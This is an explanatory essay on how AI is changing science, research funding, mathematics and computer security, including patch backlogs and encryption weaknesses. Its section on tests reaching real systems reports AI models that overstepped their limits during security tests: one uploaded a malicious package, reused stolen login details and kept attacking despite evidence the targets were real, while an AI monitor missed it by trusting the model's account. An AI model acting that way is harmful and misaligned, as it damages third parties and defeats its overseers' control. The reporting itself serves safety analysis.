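Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI, and experts checked a sample of its classifications. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, most from before the era of chatbots.

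Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists whose careers had started similarly, though ambitious scientists may still have been quicker to adopt AI.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the area each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered an area 4.63% narrower than that of other papers. Batches of AI papers were narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper,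 which suggests that many scientists were working around the same popular results without building on each other's work.

The comparison doesn't establish the abstract's claim that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and a group that publishes three times as many papers could cover more topics overall even if its papers are closer to one another in topic.

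*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and attracted more citations in both the short and long term, although the results depended on how scientists used AI. Both studies can be right. If fifty teams each apply a new method to the same protein database, every paper may be original even though together they cover a narrow range of topics.

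Evidence on the years since ChatGPT's release is more limited. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in early data on generative AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), whose title is its overall conclusion, examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 for changes such as falling topic diversity.

### When good writing stops being a clue

Language models make papers quicker to write, especially for people working in a second language. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted online before peer review, from three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then used the differences in wording to detect later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted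 authors as adopters from their first such paper and compared their output with that of similar non-adopters.

Adopters' output rose by 36% on the repository arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science). The increase was 43–89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24–46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

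These figures may overstate the effect of the tools. A scientist who is having a productive year posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so some of the apparent effect of adopting AI could have occurred without it. The figures may also understate the effect of newer tools, because the data end before much stronger models arrived.

The study also found that writing had become a misleading guide to quality. Among papers written without AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference.

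In an invented example, a health agency is looking for sound research on a new virus among 100 papers, of which 20 are strong. A quick first reading keeps 90% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones, which leaves 18 strong and 16 weak papers. AI then doubles the number of papers to 200, of which 24 are strong. The same quick reading now leaves about 22 strong and 35 weak papers. If polished writing also makes weak papers harder to spot, so that 40% of them get through, the agency has to find the 22 strong papers among about 92, which takes much longer than finding 18 among 34.

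AI may help scientists notice warnings that appeared in obscure places. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open books, newer papers and less-cited papers more often than those who came through Google. Authors who adopted language models also cited slightly newer work and were 12% more likely to cite books. Even well-known questions can have forgotten answers. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier.

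### Why arXiv limited submissions

arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to reject papers that don't meet basic standards. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions therefore took eight years to double and then only two years to double again. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators.

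arXiv attributes part of the growth to AI and complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", as Gault (2026) reports. A small proportion of authors send many of the weak papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. arXiv had already stopped accepting most review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. It had also begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and had announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

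October still set a record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years, so the limit has not visibly slowed growth. One month is too short to judge it, and submissions might have risen faster without it. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can get around it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

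Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science recorded to moderators' spare time rather than to the amount people do. A researcher with four good papers in a month has to hold two back, while someone with two poor ones can submit both. This is a real drawback, particularly if a delayed paper warns of a danger. But without a limit, the same paper might wait behind hundreds of weak ones. The solution is to check papers faster, which arXiv hopes to do.

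Some of the new errors, such as invented references, are easy to detect. The news site ChatAI describes a Lancet study of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share containing invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Software can look up whether a reference exists, but it is much harder to check whether a laboratory really carried out the experiment it describes.

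### Why limits on grant applications could discourage bold ideas

Research funders have a similar problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, warned in the Federal Register (2025) that large numbers of applications from one scientist could strain its review process. It said AI tools had enabled some scientists to submit more than 40 each. Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead scientist, with a few exceptions, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. Few scientists had been submitting more than six, so the limit mainly affects the extreme cases.

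AI is only one cause of the pressure on funders. AcademicJobs' *The Growing Tide of AI in UK Grant Proposals* says that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while success rates halved to about 26%. Part of that period came before ChatGPT. James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute, argues in the institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that generative AI probably explains a significant part of the recent increases, because they began soon after ChatGPT's release. Success rates for some calls in the EU's Horizon Europe programme have fallen as low as 2%, according to Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools*. At that rate, scientists write 50 applications for each one funded. If each application takes a month, each grant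 takes more than four years of work.

The European Research Council, which funds ambitious research chosen by scientists themselves, has instead made it harder to reapply after a rejection. Its rules for 2027 exclude applicants who received the lowest score at the first stage in any of the three previous years, or a middling score in either of the last two, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head*. More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter saying that such waiting periods would "discourage bold ideas in favour of 'safe' proposals", according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026).

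Their worry makes sense. Suppose a scientist has a safe idea with a 12% chance of funding and a bold one with a 10% chance. The scientist values a grant for the bold idea 1.5 times as much, so the bold application is worth 0.15 and the safe one 0.12. Now suppose a poor score bars the scientist from the next round, which is worth another 0.12. If reviewers disagree about bold ideas and give them a poor score half the time, the bold application is worth only 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. If the safe idea gets a poor score 20% of the time, the safe application is worth 0.12 − 0.024, or about 0.10. The scientist now prefers the safe idea, even though the funder has not become more cautious about what it supports.

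The NIH's limit avoids this problem because it restricts the number of applications without penalising failure. UKRI plans to limit applications through universities and other research organisations when it expects many. Universities would then have to choose whom to put forward, and might prefer candidates whose work looks safe.

Funders could also rely less on written proposals. Wilsdon and a co-author, Rees, argue in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* that bans on AI-written applications are "impossible to enforce", and that funders should pay more attention to a team and its previous research. A strong record is harder to fake than a polished proposal, but newcomers don't have one. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely on famous names and universities. An unknown scientist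 who had noticed a new danger could then find it harder to get others to consider it.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could look for inconsistent methods, verify claims and assess novelty, but say it is uncertain whether this would improve reviewing. Wilsdon and Rees want funders to use AI in assessment. If AI assessment worked, reviewing capacity could grow with the number of papers and proposals.

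But authors can use the same tools. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of flawed papers, and each rewritten version of a flawed paper has an independent 10% chance of being accepted. An author who tests ten versions on the same AI before submitting has a 65% chance of finding at least one that it accepts. A journal could reduce this risk by using a model that authors can't access, or by asking for data and code, which are harder to rewrite than prose.

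In a good trial, the organisers would plant known errors in some papers, then randomly assign all the papers to reviewers with or without AI. They could then count how many errors each group caught, how many sound papers it rejected and how long it took. Measuring agreement between AI and human reviewers would be a weaker test, because both might reward confident writing. The organisers would need to count the results for unusual papers separately, since a model trained on past decisions could reproduce reviewers' dislike of unusual ideas.

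Mathematicians can already write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, so persuasive writing cannot hide a faulty step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but this is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Most sciences have no comparable tool, and no program can verify that a drug is safe just by examining the paper about it.

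### Safe topics and long shots

AI could change which questions scientists choose, as well as how many papers they write. Suppose a scientist on a three-year contract can study either a common disease with millions of patient records or a rare one with a few dozen. Without AI, either topic would yield one paper a year. Because AI can analyse large sets of records, the common disease now yields three a year, while the rare one still yields one. If the scientist needs publications to get the next job, they have a strong reason to choose the common disease.

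Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major influence on where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority hardly mattered. They compare this to searching under a lamp post because the light is best there. They acknowledge that when scientists crowd into the same topics, more people repeat and extend each finding. But this crowding could be a serious problem for large risks, because some of the worst dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, have never happened and there is little data on them.

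On the other hand, cheap trials make long shots more attractive. If a trial costs c and success is worth V, it is worth trying when the chance of success is above

c/V.

If success is worth $1 million and a trial costs $20,000, the trial is worth running only if its chance of success is above 2%. If AI cuts the cost to $500, a chance above 0.05% is enough. A scientist could then test an idea that almost certainly won't work, without risking several years of their career on it.

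### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics offers a way to test the lamp-post theory. If AI draws researchers towards easy targets, its results should cluster in a few fields and consist mostly of results that a fast search can find, such as counterexamples, since a single case can disprove a general claim.

The results from 2026 don't fit that prediction. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic working with its internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

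In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. The results fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The release also illustrates how cheap trials encourage attempts that are likely to fail. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on roughly 9% of them. A mathematician who spent a year on each problem at that success rate would wait almost 11 years for a result, which would end most careers. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each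 success.

Some of the solutions also connected distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he saw a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that after OpenAI disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture in May 2026, human researchers adapted the method within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the autumn results, noted that AI had so far relied on existing techniques, often in unexpected ways. Even so, applying known methods across many fields is the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe.

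Mathematics is a favourable case, though. A proof needs no patient records or fieldwork, so a shortage of data matters much less. The results also answer questions people had already asked, some as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. Hao and colleagues worry that AI leads scientists to solve known problems instead of finding new ones, and we can't tell from a list of solved problems whether it does.

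Willison quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that people are using up good open problems faster than they can replace them, and that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas secret. If biologists did the same, others would hear about suspected hazards later and have less time to check them.

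It is also too early to say whether the new mathematics will help anyone manage risk. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. Other AI-assisted work, including cryptographic discoveries that AI companies have withheld from publication, may have practical consequences sooner.

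### Experiments that could harm other people

A failed proof hurts nobody, so mathematicians can try as many unlikely approaches as their resources allow, but some experiments can hurt people. Suppose the earlier trial, worth $1 million if it succeeds, uses a dangerous virus and has a one-in-100,000 chance of a leak that would cost other people $10 billion. Each trial then carries an expected harm of $100,000, which the laboratory doesn't pay for.

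| | Trial costs $20,000 | Trial costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success that makes the trial worthwhile for the laboratory | above 2% | above 0.05% |
| Chance of success that makes it worthwhile for society | above 12% | above 10% |

When AI makes the trial cheaper, the laboratory also wants to run experiments with a chance of success between 0.05% and 2%. These experiments benefit the laboratory, but none is worth the danger to everyone else.

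AI could also reduce the danger if scientists used it to replace experiments. If a computer model could rule out nine in ten candidate vaccines, a laboratory would need to test only the rest against the live virus. But if the model also let the laboratory design twenty times as many candidates, the laboratory would run twice as many dangerous tests as before. The safety committee that approves the tests would have twice the work, and it could no longer take a carefully written application as a sign of a careful laboratory, because AI could have written it.

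## Whether defenders keep up: the example of computer security

A safety committee with twice the work may also have AI to help it, so the outcome depends on whether its workload or its capacity grows faster. Computer security is a useful example because AI has visibly increased both the number of known software flaws and the ability to repair them, and several organisations count the results.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets outsiders do something they shouldn't, such as read a hospital's records. An exploit is a way to use the flaw, and a patch fixes it. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch and get every user to install it, while attackers need only one flaw that some users haven't patched.

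### Why a faster team can respond more slowly

The queueing model that applied to an official's cases also applies to a team that fixes flaws. The average time from a report's arrival to its completion is

time = 1/(capacity − load).

A team that can fix 100 flaws a month and receives 80 reports a month takes an average of 1/20 of a month, or about a day and a half, to fix a flaw after it is reported. Suppose AI raises the team's capacity by 30%, to 130, while other people's AI raises the number of reports by 50%, to 120. The team then fixes 50% more flaws, but the average time to fix one doubles to 1/10 of a month, or three days.

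Response time depends on the gap between capacity and load. To keep its average at a day and a half, the team could accept at most 30 extra reports a month, a rise of 37.5%. If it received more reports than it could handle, the backlog would grow every month and the average response time would keep rising. Real teams can protect themselves by fixing the worst flaws first, if they can tell which those are.

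### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

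Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. This was a large practical trial of the idea that developers should let defenders use the strongest systems first.

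An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already launched, was about three months ahead. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview were therefore ahead by roughly four months of normal progress, a short lead for a hospital that needs a year to install a new defence.

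The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and judged severity better, both of which save people's time.

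The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch AI's review gives that denial some support, but the jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws looks real. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

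### From finding flaws to fixing them

By May, Anthropic was reporting that people could no longer verify and patch flaws as fast as AI found them. The table shows its results for serious flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Stage | Serious flaws by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
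| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About a third of the reported flaws went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably leaves out the 455 flaws that nobody had patched yet, so the true average is likely longer.

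Many of those reports were only a few weeks old, but the backlog kept growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). By the end of November, the figures were 5,087 flaws, 680 projects and 629 patches (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). If both sources count the same things, Anthropic reported about 550 flaws a month between those dates, while maintainers patched about 85. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

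Other counts look worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, disputes part of this reading. For example, the list leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. The list may also be slow to record fixes, since EconoTimes reported almost three times as many a few weeks later.

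Companies that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Businesses using a publicly available Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies have paid staff who know the code and can change it without asking anyone, whereas a volunteer may have only a few evenings a month to work on it.

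Poor reports take up some of the maintainers' time. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers receive large numbers of low-quality reports written with AI. VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's own scanner. At that rate, they have to read more than two reports to find one real flaw. Journal moderators and grant reviewers who receive AI-written submissions have the same problem. Companies that send security reports could reduce the burden on maintainers by checking each report first and attaching a tested patch, which would move the work to the people with the most access to AI.

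### How fast attackers respond

The number of flaws disclosed each month across the software industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited in Greig's *Google* (2026). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that, by one count, the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. It quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes most of the increase in disclosed flaws to people using AI to search for them.

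Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws, and researchers disagree about how quickly that number is growing:

- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.
- Cisco's security researchers found that disclosures rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
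- VulnCheck found that the exploited share stayed at about 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with disclosures.

All three suggest that exploitation has increased, but no faster than disclosure. They don't measure harm, because one flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones. They also show why choosing the right flaws to patch matters. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October. At the time, attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws.

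Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI more for this than for finding unknown flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

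A single case illustrates why faster patching may not be enough, though it can't establish how long attackers usually take. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to build an exploit from it, leaving the hospital exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the hospital's time to 20 days and the attackers' time to 4, the hospital is exposed for 16 days, even though it installs the patch 10 days sooner.

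Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day deadline for serious flaws in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw, but it could leave users worse off if a volunteer developer can't write a patch in time.

The surge may be temporary. Cisco's researchers expect it to level off once AI has worked through old code. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (April 2026), Google's Francis deSouza also predicted that software would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition. If a project has 600 old flaws and its maintainers fix 50 a month, they can clear the backlog in a year, provided new code adds no flaws. If new code adds 20 a month, clearing it takes 20 months, and if it adds 60, the maintainers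 never finish. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether developers use AI to write safer code or only to write more of it.

Organisations that use old software can't wait for that outcome. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and benefit from alarm, but they also see attacks and new AI capabilities earlier than most people.

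### When tests reached real systems

AI companies have unusually good tools for managing computer risks, so their accidents are evidence of how much care well-equipped firms take. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the models connected. The tests also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, as is standard when measuring what a model can do.

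In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. It found no attempt by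 the models to hide the attacks or pursue any goal beyond the assigned task.

These incidents were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. But AI makes it cheaper to run tests, and at the same rate, ten times as many runs would produce about 60 such cases.

Several protections failed, which should worry regulators. Tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The first search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 record, the system missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. An AI monitor gives little independent protection if it accepts the monitored model's account of events.

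Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it isn't a complete solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the AI Security Institute, where its internet access was intentional. In a similar failure in July, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

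Anthropic responded more openly than many firms would. It searched about 481 million records, notified the organisations affected, published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. When it tested newer models in a copy of one of the scenarios, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is an improvement, but Anthropic discovered the behaviour by accident, so it does not yet know where its safety limits are.

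### Weaknesses in encryption

Some flaws are much harder to repair. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A faster method for solving one of these problems weakens every system that depends on that problem, and repairing those systems means switching to encryption that uses different mathematics.

In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic published the attacks because they didn't affect any system in use. Later discoveries were more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to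 the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both companies now aim to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Many other organisations may take far longer, because governments had set deadlines running to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

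*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the findings alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American code-breaking. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some officials feared that China might steal the work. The Trump administration reportedly asked the companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

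The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption earns trust by surviving determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, says this is an ideal time for AI to get good at code-breaking because the world is already choosing new standards. The exception, for Green, would be if AI undermined all the mathematical problems cryptographers could use.

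Goldwasser's case is strongest for research that looks for weaknesses, because defenders learn from the first discovery what they need to replace. The companies brought their own plans forward by years after making these findings. Once defenders know they must replace a method, further work on breaking it adds less to the warning and gives a thief more to steal. Pausing that work temporarily could be sensible, but pausing tests of the new standards would be a mistake, since banks and governments are about to depend on them. Even a quick replacement can't protect messages that spies have already copied and may decrypt later.

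### Where repairs are slower

Ordinary software is an easy case for defenders, because a company can test a patch quickly and send it to millions of computers overnight. Fields with slower repairs have more dangers awaiting repair at any one time. If dangers arrive at a steady rate, the average number awaiting repair is that rate multiplied by the repair time. With one new danger a month, a field that takes two weeks to repair each one has an average of about 0.5 awaiting repair, while a field that takes a year has 12.

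Biology is closer to the second field. Even a quickly designed vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people to give the injections. Learning how to make a virus more dangerous also doesn't remove the danger, as patching a software flaw does. This strengthens the case for restricting some biological findings, as the AI companies did with encryption. But biological attackers are slower too, because they need materials and laboratory skills, so a long repair time doesn't by itself mean they will win.

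In finance, AI can sometimes stop a loss before it happens. Mythos Preview helped one Glasswing bank block a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The damage from a bad lending model is harder to repair. A bank can replace the model within weeks, but it may hold the loans that the model approved for another twenty years. Announcing the fault could also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, so a supervisor might have to arrange emergency funding before telling the public.

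## Whether competition lets institutions choose safety

A bank, laboratory or government may be able to spend more on safety and still choose not to, because a rival that spends less could overtake it. If so, AI could make every institution richer and more capable without making any of them more careful.

### What safety would be worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of their income people should spend on making it safer. The people in the model care only about their own lives. They can give up consumption for a decade, and the more they give up, the lower the chance of extinction at the end of it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

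s/(1−s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the chance of extinction, η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. With a 1% chance of extinction and an η of only 0.01, the best share of income to spend is about 1.8%.

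In the main version, Jones assumes that spending could lower a 1% risk to 0.5% at best, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When Jones drew the uncertain quantities at random ten million times, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the draws.

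In the other third it was almost always zero, because the first dollar bought too little safety. In the main version, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy about 30 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep the money. The answer therefore depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which Jones has to assume. There are also probably too few qualified people to spend 8% of American GDP, over $2 trillion a year, on AI safety.

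In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety. They list measures such as prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring and AI safety research, and expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these measures together would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

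Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley consider cautious. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

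Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year, while Jones's 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. The figures differ partly because Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures is worth buying, whereas Jones looks for the point at which another dollar is no longer worth spending.

The known spending figures are small and incomplete. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation. The estimate that $100 million was spent worldwide on reducing existential risk in 2020 is old and narrow, but even if the true figure were now a hundred times as large, it would be about 0.01% of world output.

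AI companies' spending on safety is especially hard to count. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is difficult to separate from work on product quality. For example, a company that stops its model from inventing medical advice makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

### Why getting richer may not be enough

In 2020 Carl Shulman gave a reason why wealth might not close this gap. He was objecting to Aschenbrenner's early model, in which a richer society chooses to spend more on safety. Another reader quoted the objection under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post where Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold, had presented the model.

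Shulman objected that the model lets one planner choose for the whole world. Such a planner would never build nuclear arsenals. Real countries build them because they fear conquest, and Shulman argued that this fear can drive dangerous spending "no matter how high consumption levels are". A richer country has more to lose from defeat as well as from extinction.

Shulman also blamed less dramatic failures, namely that even the largest countries contain a small fraction of the people at risk and that politicians care more about their own careers than about national results. His later calculation with Thornley suggests that national selfishness can't be the whole explanation. Their list of measures is worth funding even if the US government counts only American lives, about 4% of the world's, so a government that still doesn't fund it is neglecting its own citizens too.

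The race for the atomic bomb illustrates how a rival can affect the risks people accept. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, recalled in a 1956 memoir thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity by igniting the oceans. But the project continued after calculations put the chance slightly below Compton's limit of about three in a million. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls that level of precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists were using the wrong theory. Designers of an early hydrogen bomb made this kind of mistake when they misjudged one ingredient, and their bomb was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

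### How a small lead leads to less safety

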